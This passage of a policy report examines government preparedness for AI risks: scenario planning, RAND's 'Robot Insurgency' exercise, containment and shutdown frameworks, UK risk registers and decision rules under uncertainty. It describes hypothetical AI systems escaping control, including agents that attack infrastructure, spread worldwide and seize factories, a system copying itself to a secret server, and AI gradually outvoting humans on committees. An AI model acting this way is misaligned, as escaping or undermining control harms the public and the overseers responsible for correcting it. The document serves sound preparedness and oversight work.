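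Other experiments are more encouraging. Paul Schoemaker, a specialist in decision making, found in 1993 that management students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building scenarios. This is usually an improvement, since people tend to make such ranges too narrow. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied transport planners judging long-range investments. A single scenario shifted the planners' views towards whatever would be useful in that future. After considering several, they tended to favour more flexible options, which are often what a government needs when it cannot tell which future is coming.

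These studies suggest that scenarios are better for questioning a plan than for estimating probabilities. They did not test scenarios about AI, and they measured people's judgements rather than whether an organisation fared better years later. The Government Office for Science reports that departments use its AI scenarios widely, which is evidence of demand but not of better decisions. Foresight for technology governance also has no standard method, according to a literature review cited by the think tank CFG, so researchers would struggle to compare results across exercises.

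Officials who want probabilities can reduce the effect of a vivid story by collecting estimates before anyone reads the narratives. They can ask again afterwards, check that the estimates for incompatible futures add up to no more than 100%, and make people explain any large change.

Vividness may also distort which risks get attention. In a small public study of the 2023 scenarios, the Government Office for Science found that people could imagine AI's risks more easily than its opportunities. A rogue system that copies itself to a secret server is probably also easier to imagine than a tax office whose staff slowly forget how to check an assessment. A scenario team can partly correct for this by describing the tax office in as much detail, with named jobs, dates and a day when the software fails.

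## Crisis exercises and emergency response plans

Unlike reading a scenario, taking part in a tabletop exercise requires people to decide how to respond to an AI emergency, usually with too little time and information. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on loss of control that RAND calls "Robot Insurgency".

### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different people each time. It designed each two-hour run for 10 to 16 participants, who needed no preparation. They played the principals of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a security crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and an expert briefed the group before each of two rounds. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise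 much like the present.

The exercise begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are under way in other countries. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the group has to advise the president. When it meets again a week later in the story, investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

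Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Welcome partner |
| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly across borders | Essential partner |

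A president could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its help with a rogue AI system. A group that blamed China in the first round might therefore have alienated a country whose help it needed a week later. The pressure to act made this mistake more likely, because participants who feared further attacks leaned towards more aggressive responses. Participants also looked for steps that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised.

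In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or what to disconnect first, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Any shutdown would also need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Participants wanted specialists who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system, backups for services such as finance and healthcare, and a communication channel to China set up before the crisis. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials might not be able to coordinate any of this.

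Participants still disagreed on some points after learning the cause. In the two runs where they discussed the public's role, some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Everyone wanted to strike back at the agents, but their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area.

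### What four discussions can establish

Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. In the third run, 11 of the 12 participants were analysts, nine of them junior. Agreement across the four groups may therefore partly reflect how people who study AI and national security already think. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so differences between groups are harder to explain.

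The exercise provides no evidence about how likely such an attack is, because RAND chose to emphasise loss of control. Participants also knew the cause for certain, which a real government might never do.

Even a single run can reveal a gap, though. If experienced officials need a list of what to disconnect and do not know of one, somebody should find out whether it exists. But the exercise cannot show that the list would have helped, because no group had it. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future groups some of the missing tools, such as a quick way to trace an attack, which would better test whether those tools help. RAND had completed 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios by the time its researcher Rich Girven described the wider series. That averages fewer than six runs per scenario, still too few to measure the effect of any one tool reliably.

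### The outages of November 2026

A series of technology failures in November 2026 gave governments a much milder version of RAND's first round. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected explanations for the failures.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace tools | A hidden defect in a network fix |
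| 13 November | US air travel, with a nationwide ground stop of over four hours | A malfunction in the aviation regulator's network |
| 16 November | Some transactions at the bank JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, or urgent security patches |

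The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or malicious, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its failure. But news also emerged that month of a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system, and it was not clear who was responsible. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that the outages set off a spree of panic buying, which began before their causes were settled.

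AI did play an indirect part, because AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. The NSA said its network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance", while Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patches that followed the PHP alert. Both accounts may be true, but the right response depends on the cause. Officials should slow down and test patches more carefully if the patches are breaking systems, but hurry if attackers are exploiting the flaws.

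The best response depended on a cause that was uncertain at first, as in RAND's exercise. None of the outages was a loss of control over AI, so a plan that began only once officials had confirmed AI's involvement would never have started. Officials can order some steps before they know the cause, such as restoring services from backups and preserving the records that investigators will need.

### Agreeing that there is a crisis

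Officials may also lose time deciding whether they are facing a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

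The government's support for FlowGPT made the decision harder, because acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had failed too. Officials also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer would no longer have been enough. These exercises were about misuse, but a government could have the same conflict of interest in a loss-of-control crisis, especially if its departments depended on the system.

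Cybersecurity agencies already grade incidents by severity, and their experience shows why the threshold for involving ministers should not be too low. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, the National Cyber Security Centre classed 204 of the 429 incidents in its 2025 review as "nationally significant". That is about four a week, far too many for ministers to meet about each one. The label covers three levels of severity, and only the highest is a "national cyber emergency". An AI plan would also need one threshold for alerting specialists and a much higher one for calling in the cabinet.

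### From detection to recovery

A response plan has five parts, which Gruetzemacher bases on the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents:

1. **Detect:** someone notices behaviour that may mean people have lost control, using early warnings like those described earlier.
2. **Verify:** investigators check whether the report is true, which systems are involved and whether anyone is directing them.
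3. **Contain:** operators stop the system from doing further damage, even if they cannot yet get rid of it.
4. **Remove the threat:** specialists make sure that the danger will not return when the restrictions end.
5. **Recover:** the government and companies restore services, and repair any damage that the response itself caused.

The order of the last three steps matters. A government that restores every connection as soon as the damage stops may recreate the conditions in which the incident began, but waiting until nobody has any doubt may leave people without essential services for weeks.

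Gruetzemacher recommends different kinds of containment for accidental and adversarial loss of control. For accidental cases, automatic circuit-breakers would interrupt systems that were reacting to each other too quickly for people to step in. Stock exchanges already halt trading after a sharp fall, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. After the interruption, no system is trying to restart the chain reaction, so operators can investigate and switch the systems back on fairly soon. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

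A fixed automatic response is less suitable for an AI system that is working against people, because the system may adapt to it. Gruetzemacher instead proposes increasingly severe steps, each requiring approval from a more senior level. Officials would keep each step in place until they verified that the threat was gone. This resembles the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy, but its main purpose is to keep the response proportionate rather than to signal to an opponent.

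Officials may be unable to tell the two kinds of case apart during an incident, so they could decide what to automate based on how much harm a false alarm would do. Automatically pausing one company's agents for an hour is reasonable in either case, but no automatic system should be able to black out a country because of a faulty reading. This partly matches Gruetzemacher's framework, which generally rules out automatic triggers for the most drastic measures.

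### The harm that a shutdown could do

The framework divides containment measures into three classes. The mildest affect at most one data centre. The second class includes restrictions on networks and computing across a country, and the most severe is a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure such as electricity.

Such a shutdown could kill many people even if it stopped the AI system. Hospitals need power for life support, water companies need it for pumps, and food suppliers rely on computer networks to know what to deliver and where. Gruetzemacher warns that the loss of medical care, food and water could affect billions of people. The harm would also keep growing while specialists tried to remove the threat.

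Gruetzemacher suggests that a measure is warranted once an incident has done about as much damage as the measure would do. That could mean waiting too long, because a shutdown cannot undo damage already done. Leaders should compare the harm a shutdown would cause with the harm it would prevent, allowing for the chance of a false alarm.

The earlier example of a warning test gives a rough idea of the sums. After two independent alarms, there was about a 72% chance that the system was dangerous. A shutdown that was certain to work would then be worthwhile, on average, if the harm it could prevent was more than

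1 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 1.4

times the harm it would cause. If it had only an even chance of working, the figure would double to about 2.8. Closing a data centre for a day would easily pass this test if the system there might cripple a bank. Cutting off a country's electricity would pass only if the alternative was a catastrophe, and many leaders would want a much wider margin before causing certain deaths to prevent possible ones.

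Preparation can make a shutdown less harmful. Gruetzemacher recommends more resilient supplies of food, medicine and power, partly because leaders who know that the public can cope are more likely to act in time. These supplies would also help in a storm or a war. Enfeeblement makes a shutdown more harmful, because fewer people could keep services running by hand.

### Who can order a shutdown

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warn that ordinary cybersecurity may be insufficient, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. They want AI developers to prepare rapid containment measures, agree on when to escalate an incident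 and train regularly for such incidents.

In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that British ministers lack the legal powers they would need in an AI emergency (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). The centre wants ministers to have emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. It considers the current reliance on voluntary commitments fragile.

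A government would need both legal powers and response procedures. Legal powers are of little use to a minister who does not know what to order, and a company may not follow its own procedures if doing so would cost it a great deal of money.

The centre's finding needs some qualification, because ministers do have general emergency powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy or communications. They could probably use such regulations to order a British data centre to shut down. But they would have to be satisfied that existing law was inadequate or too slow, and the regulations would lapse after 30 days unless ministers made new ones. The Act was also not written with AI companies in mind, so officials could lose hours working out what it allowed.

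Britain's preparations for the Second World War show the value of planning early. The government's War Book set out what each department would do when war began. Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that officials could not have designed or carried out the 1939 edition without existing emergency powers and a series of earlier War Books going back to 1911.

British MPs have also proposed a power specific to AI. Okoone's *MPs propose establishing a legal “kill switch” for rogue AI systems* describes a plan to let the Secretary of State disable AI systems in an emergency. Such an order would be most useful against a system running in Britain and could do little about one running abroad. A later section considers how governments might abuse such powers.

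Other countries have gaps too. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, notes that California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but that "reporting is not response". It says the United States has no federal plan for when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. China put AI security incidents in its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes this as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That may be right, but including AI incidents in the plan does not show that anyone has worked out or practised a response.

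### What AI companies are planning

AI companies are also making plans, partly for the political backlash that would follow an AI disaster. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately preparing for this. They thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. Opinions from unnamed people are a weak basis for a forecast, but these people know the technology well and have little commercial reason to spread alarm.

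According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because companies want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may well rehearse technical containment too, and governments could find out whether they do by holding joint drills with them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommends that leading AI companies take part in regular tests of the national response.

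### Rehearsing a slow decline

None of these exercises would work well for enfeeblement or a gradual loss of human influence. A tabletop exercise needs an event that brings decision-makers together and a choice they must make that day, and a slow decline might never produce either. Talking about a skill also doesn't test it, so ministers could only guess whether their staff can still work without AI.

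Influence can shrink in the same unremarkable way. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes a mathematical model that counts the people and AI systems in the groups able to settle a decision. If AI systems replace two members of a five-person committee that decides by majority, the three remaining people can still settle any question among themselves. Once an AI system replaces a third member, the AI members can outvote the people every time. The third replacement would look just like the first two, so probably nobody would call an emergency meeting.

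Emergency plans can make a slow decline worse. Gruetzemacher classes a gradual loss of control through dependence as accidental, which in this framework calls for circuit-breakers. But cutting off the AI would suddenly expose the loss of human skills, possibly in a hospital or a control room, without restoring those skills.

An exercise on enfeeblement would have to test real work. A benefits office, for example, could spend a week processing claims without AI. Staff would get little notice, so they could not practise beforehand. The AI system would keep running in the background so that a separate team could compare its decisions with the staff's and step in if someone was about to lose money they needed for food or rent. Halfway through the week, the organisers might send home the one employee who remembered the old procedures, to see whether the others could manage without them.

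Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims a day and staff can process only 400 by hand. After five days, 3,000 claims are waiting. If the office can process 1,200 a day once it resumes using AI, it needs another 15 working days to clear the backlog. A one-week exercise would cause about a month of delays. The office could start with a tenth of its claims and staff, which would leave a backlog of 300, but this would not show whether the whole office could coordinate its work without AI.

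A test of one office could also hide a national shortage of experienced staff, because that office might borrow them from neighbouring offices. Several offices would need to stop using AI in the same week to show how many experienced staff the country still had.

A week-long test can show that staff have lost a skill, but not whether they could regain it in time. To find out, the organisers could retrain a random half of the staff and repeat the test two months later. The test would also give everyone some practice at working unaided, as regular manual flying does for pilots, so an office that held one every year might keep its skills partly as a result.

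## National risk registers and whether warnings lead to action

A drill may show that a benefits office can no longer process claims by hand, but little will change unless somebody has the duty and the money to retrain the staff. Many governments keep a national risk register, which lists the dangers they plan for, ranks them and helps officials decide who should deal with each. Britain has published one since 2008.

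### How a danger gets into the register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July. It is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning, explains how officials assess each danger:

1. They consult experts inside and outside government to identify it.
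2. A lead department, usually the one that handles the subject day to day, becomes its owner.
3. The department describes a reasonable worst case, leaving out highly unlikely extremes.
4. It estimates how likely that case is and how much harm it would do.
5. A panel of specialists with an independent chair challenges the result.

Both scores run from 1 to 5. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, 2 means up to 1%, 3 means up to 5%, 4 means up to 25%, and 5 means anything higher. Officials base the impact score on seven kinds of harm, including casualties, economic costs and damage to the international order. The 2026 edition has 95 entries. A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, based on a worst case in which half the population falls ill.

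The scores let ministers compare a flood with a terrorist attack. The lead department must then ensure that plans for response and recovery exist. Because it also does the scoring, it could be tempted to understate a danger that would be expensive to prepare for. The outside panels may help to prevent this.

### AI in the British system

AI mostly falls outside this scoring. In 2025 the UK government assessed it as one of 26 risks in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The entry on AI covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses, but not loss of control. It mentions that automation could reduce income tax revenue, which is one sign of an AI-run economy. Its only reference to deskilling describes a possible benefit rather than enfeeblement, suggesting that AI could simplify some jobs and open them to more people.

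According to Longterm Wiki, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control* on 3 February 2026. Later that month an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office, Dan Jarvis (2026) did not say whether it would, but replied that the science department, DSIT, kept its own AI risk register, which included them.

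The MP asked DSIT who coordinated the government's preparations. In his answer, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the AI minister, described research at the AI Security Institute and a funding consortium distributing up to £27 million for work on alignment. He did not name any body or process that coordinated preparations across departments. Research may make loss of control less likely, but it does not give hospitals or electricity companies a plan for what to do if control is lost.

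The UK's July 2026 register changed little for AI. In its guide, the government still classes AI as a chronic risk and says it "continues to monitor how current and emerging AI capabilities impact the risks" in the register. It gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks, none of which is about an AI system escaping control. They cover failures of digital systems, disruption to data infrastructure, cyberattacks on data infrastructure and on water, interference in democracy, disruption to criminal justice and damage to the gas network.

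The new entry on digital failure comes closest to covering enfeeblement, since the government links it to the country's reliance on vulnerable technology. It draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty security update crashed millions of computers. But repairing computers would not restore skills that staff have lost.

Whenever officials update the register, the guide requires the owner of each acute risk to provide evidence of how chronic risks such as AI affect it. This rule could be more useful than any of the new entries. For example, the department responsible for power cuts might have to find out whether engineers who now rely on AI would take longer to restart the grid by hand.

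### Why the three outcomes fit badly

Officials would struggle to score the risk of loss of control, or to choose a reasonable worst case for it, because it has no base rate (a record of how often it has happened). They cannot exclude "highly unlikely" scenarios without some idea of what is likely, and the possible scenarios range from a day without a cloud service to human extinction.

Expert opinion does not settle how a register should score AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own. Assuming business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Catastrophic harm included, for example, over a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. A 10% chance would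 score 4 for likelihood in the British register, the same as a pandemic, while a sceptic who put the chance at 0.1% would score it 1.

The survey's estimates are also hard to accept together. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

The risks overlap, so the true total would be lower, but it is still a reason to treat the individual figures with caution.

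But the lack of a base rate is a weak reason to leave loss of control out of the register. The register already includes a nuclear miscalculation between other countries and an attack on a NATO ally, which officials have to score mainly by judgement. They could do the same for a specific AI incident, such as an agent that spreads through cloud services and disrupts a region's electricity for three days. Assessing it over the two-year period used for malicious acts seems more suitable than the five-year period used for accidents, because AI changes quickly.

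Enfeeblement and an AI-run economy do not fit the scoring, because neither has a start date. Asking for the chance that enfeeblement "occurs" by 2031 makes little sense when some offices may already have lost skills and others may never lose them. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* is better suited to slow change, and it includes a workshop method for tracing consequences up to 20 years ahead. But chronic risks have no scores that would let ministers rank them against floods, so ministers may find it easier to put off acting on them.

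Also, no single department would naturally be responsible for all of either enfeeblement or the shift to an AI-run economy. For enfeeblement, each department would check only its own services. In an AI-run economy, the Treasury would notice the change in tax revenue, the business department would deal with the firms, and the welfare department would pay the people who lost their jobs.

### Registers and assessments elsewhere

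China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the dangers of AI, along with disruption to employment and education. It proposes grading AI risks by a system's setting, capability and scale of use. This avoids the base-rate problem, because officials can observe all three before anything goes wrong. However, the framework is technical guidance, largely for AI developers and users, rather than a register that assigns each danger to a ministry. A Chinese road map for AI standards also shows growing concern about loss of control, according to the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Security Boulevard's *The Global State of Technology Risk in 2026* (2026).

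In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess the most extreme dangers, plan for the public's basic needs and test the plan in an exercise. RAND's first assessment for the department, in 2024, covered AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The Act requires a new assessment only every ten years, which is far too slow for AI, although it is reasonable for asteroids.

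The *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, is much narrower. It covers only the security of AI that public bodies use, so it will not detect a shift towards an AI-run economy, but the centre will revise its guidance to public bodies in response.

### The pandemic warnings

Listing a risk in the register does not guarantee that anyone will prepare for it. Pandemic flu had been at or near the top of Britain's register for more than a decade before Covid-19. In the 2017 edition, the government warned that a flu pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It listed new infectious diseases separately, with a worst case of about 100 deaths. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

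In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic. The organisers concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities could not meet the extreme demands of such an outbreak, and listed 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020 the government had fully acted on only eight. It did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, so outsiders could do little to make it act faster.

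Preparing to leave the European Union without a deal caused part of the delay. The National Audit Office found that the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to this work. Leaving the EU had a fixed date, a large budget and constant attention from ministers and the press, while pandemic planning had a lead department but no deadline.

Finishing the Cygnus list would not have been enough to prepare Britain for Covid-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had concentrated on coping with flu and paid too little attention to stopping a different disease from spreading. Officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice in February 2016, but by 2020 they had not resolved the questions it raised about quarantine and contact tracing.

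The Inquiry recommended that planners consider a range of scenarios instead of a single reasonable worst case. It also recommended that the Cabinet Office, rather than lead departments, take charge of emergencies that affect the whole country's systems. Both recommendations matter for AI. If the register's only AI scenario were a rogue agent attacking power stations, departments might prepare only for a cyberattack.

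The Cabinet Office has since made some of these changes. It reports that pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread, and that it has taken a stronger role in emergencies affecting the whole system, though the lead-department model remains. It is also reviewing how the classified assessment could use several scenarios for each risk, with changes to follow from 2027. In autumn 2025 the government ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise so far, and used the early findings in a new strategy in March 2026. The full report is due this winter, about a year after the exercise, although the Inquiry had recommended publishing findings within three months.

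### Permanent foresight bodies

Finland and Singapore are the usual examples of countries that take the future seriously, but it is hard to show that their foresight bodies changed major decisions. Finland's Committee for the Future has 17 members of parliament and has been permanent since 2000. It responds to the government's report on the future, but seldom handles bills and has no money to spend on preparations. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2009, is closer to decisions because it is part of the prime minister's office, but it too can only advise.

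Finland had a state stockpile of masks to open in March 2020, when many countries were running short. The stockpile existed because a specific body, the National Emergency Supply Agency, had to keep one under its legal duty to prepare, and had a steady income from an energy levy to pay for it. The agency still bought some masks that were unsuitable for hospitals, and its head resigned as a result.

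Singapore opened a 330-bed centre for infectious diseases in 2019, just before Covid-19. It built the centre mainly because of the SARS outbreak of 2003, which happened before the Centre for Strategic Futures existed. Despite its foresight work and its experience of SARS, Singapore failed to prevent large Covid-19 outbreaks in crowded dormitories for migrant workers.

These bodies may still help indirectly by getting politicians and officials used to thinking about distant dangers. Neither country is a clean test, because both also had small populations, capable public services and close control of their borders. Britain's AI scenarios have less formal weight than a Finnish report on the future. The Government Office for Science labels them "not a statement of policy", and departments do not have to reply to them.

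### Who has to act in Britain

The pandemic record suggests that a warning is more likely to lead to action if it has a named owner, a budget, a deadline and outside scrutiny. This checklist was drawn up in hindsight from a few cases, and nobody has tested it properly. An owner alone is not enough, since pandemic planning had one.

Ownership of AI risks changed six days after the 2026 register came out. On 20 July, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave Narayan a seat in the cabinet and broke up DSIT, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). DSIT's work went to the business department, the culture department and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which took over the AI Security Institute and houses a new AI Taskforce. It is unclear from the public announcements who now keeps DSIT's AI risk register, which includes loss of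 control.

Moving AI security closer to the prime minister could help, because his office can give orders that a single department cannot. But the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* also makes the AI Taskforce responsible for spreading AI through the public sector. Enfeeblement would be a side effect of that work, and a team that ministers judge by how many offices adopt AI has little reason to look for offices that can no longer manage without it. In Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, the Cabinet Office describes the Taskforce's remit in terms of better public services, growth and prosperity.

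The reorganisation could also cause delays. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected it to take 12 months, a period he compared to three generations of leading AI models, according to Computer Weekly.

The government has since paid more attention to security. In September it made Jade Leung security adviser to the Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In October it promised changes to the law and a new response to AI incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day, whereas disclosure took four years for Cygnus.

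| Test | Loss of control | Enfeeblement and an AI-run economy |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Partly: the AI minister answers for it and the AI Security Institute studies it | No: many departments each have a part |
| Budget | Yes for research, unclear for emergency preparations | None in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* |
| Deadline | No public date for a finished plan | Only for a new analysis, due before the end of this Parliament |
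| Outside scrutiny | Some, through MPs and published tests of models | Little |

By these tests, Britain is better prepared for loss of control than for the slower outcomes, though it still has more research than planning. In December, the Institute for Government was still asking what Burnham's government could do to manage AI's risks, in *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026). The deadline for the next *Chronic Risks Analysis* is weak because this Parliament can last until 2029, when the entry on AI could be four years old.

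Britain could fill some of these gaps without a new institution. The Cabinet Office is setting up independent panels to examine the country's readiness for the most damaging emergencies, and it ran a pilot in December 2025. One panel could examine readiness for a loss of control over AI and publish its findings, and ministers would have to reply by a set date. Ministers would first need to say which department is responsible for responding to such an emergency, as distinct from researching the risk.

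Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2021) made a more ambitious proposal to create eight new government units with day-to-day responsibility for extreme risks. This would make it clearer who is responsible for the risk of loss of control. It would work less well for enfeeblement, because a central unit cannot retrain every hospital's staff, and departments might assume that the problem was no longer theirs. Each department could instead remain responsible for its own services, while the Cabinet Office set a common test and compared the results. The National Audit Office could then check whether departments had carried out the test honestly.

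An AI-run economy would need a different arrangement because no single service would fail. The Treasury is the most plausible owner of this risk because it depends on tax from people's work and can influence every other department's budget. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent fiscal watchdog, already reports on long-term risks to the public finances. It could also report the share of tax that comes from human work, and the Treasury could commit to explain what it would do if that share fell below a stated level.

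## Choosing measures when probabilities are disputed

A ministry that accepts responsibility for one of these risks still has to decide how much to spend on it. One adviser may put the chance of a severe outcome at 1% and another at 50%, and no past record can show which of them is right.

Officials can first discard any option that is sometimes worse than another and never better, such as an AI system that costs more than its rival and performs no better in any future. Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that nearly all researchers accept this step, but that no single rule is best for choosing among the remaining options.

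### Expected loss and regret

Suppose a government can wait, prepare moderately or prepare heavily, and the future will be mild or severe. The losses below are invented and include the cost of preparing.

| Option | Loss in a mild future | Loss in a severe future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Moderate preparation | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Heavy preparation | 30 | 20 | 30 |

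A country loses more from heavy preparation in the mild future because part of what it loses is the benefit of AI, and that benefit is worth less if AI turns out to be dangerous.

To compare expected losses, officials weight each loss by its probability. If p is the chance of the severe future, the expected losses are:

- waiting: 100p
- moderate preparation: 5 + 35p
- heavy preparation: 30 − 10p

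Moderate preparation beats waiting once p is above about 8%, and heavy preparation is best above about 56%. Advisers who put the chance at 10% and 50% can therefore agree on moderate preparation without settling their dispute. An adviser who says 1% would still prefer to wait. Dominitz and Manski object to this kind of calculation, arguing that people often have little credible basis for choosing any starting probability.

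Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, and it needs no probabilities. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defines regret as the gap between an option's result and the best result achievable in the same future. In the severe future, waiting leads to a loss of 100 and the lowest possible loss is 20, so waiting has a regret of 80. Minimax regret here favors moderate preparation. Maximin, a more cautious rule based only on each option's worst result, would favor heavy preparation.

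Manski has also shown that minimax regret can favour splitting a population between two policies, which balances the two possible mistakes. If a third of hospitals prepared heavily and the rest moderately, the largest regret would fall from 20 to about 13. This works only if each hospital's losses are separate, so it would not suit a national power grid.

A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option it would reject can change its choice among the others. A lobbyist could therefore change the decision by proposing an option that nobody wants. Suppose someone proposes a ban on advanced AI that would lose 60 in the mild future and nothing in the severe one. The rule would not choose the ban, because its largest regret is 60. But the ban reduces the lowest possible loss in the severe future from 20 to 0. This raises moderate preparation's largest regret to 40, so the rule now chooses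 heavy preparation.

Climate researchers already use the rule where their models disagree. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares each policy with the best one for each version of the world, and also tests minimising average regret instead of maximum regret. Averaging gives every version equal weight, which has the same effect as assuming they are all equally likely.

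### How the answer depends on the losses

The next table changes the losses in the severe future and leaves those in the mild future alone.

| Assumption | Severe losses: wait, moderate, heavy | Minimax regret chooses | Moderate has the lowest expected loss when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100, 40, 20 | Moderate | 8% to 56% |
| Moderate preparation works less well | 100, 60, 20 | Heavy | 11% to 38% |
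| The severe future is ten times as bad | 1,000, 400, 200 | Heavy | 0.8% to 11% |
| Preparation hardly helps | 100, 99, 97 | Wait | 83% to 93% |

Whether preparation works can matter as much as how likely a severe outcome is, and it is easier to investigate. A government can run a drill to test a hospital's backup plan, but it cannot observe the probability of losing control of AI.

### Robust decision making

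Robust decision making takes this kind of testing much further. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts start with a proposed plan, use a computer model to test it in many plausible futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan and test it again. A robust plan does reasonably well in most of these futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

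*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes an early example in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology and a combination of the two. They selected 1,611 plausible sets of assumptions and identified the five factors that mattered most to the decision. The combination could do better than the tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and the new technology became cheaper or better understood as more people adopted it. Ministers could then debate whether those conditions were likely to hold instead of arguing over one forecast.

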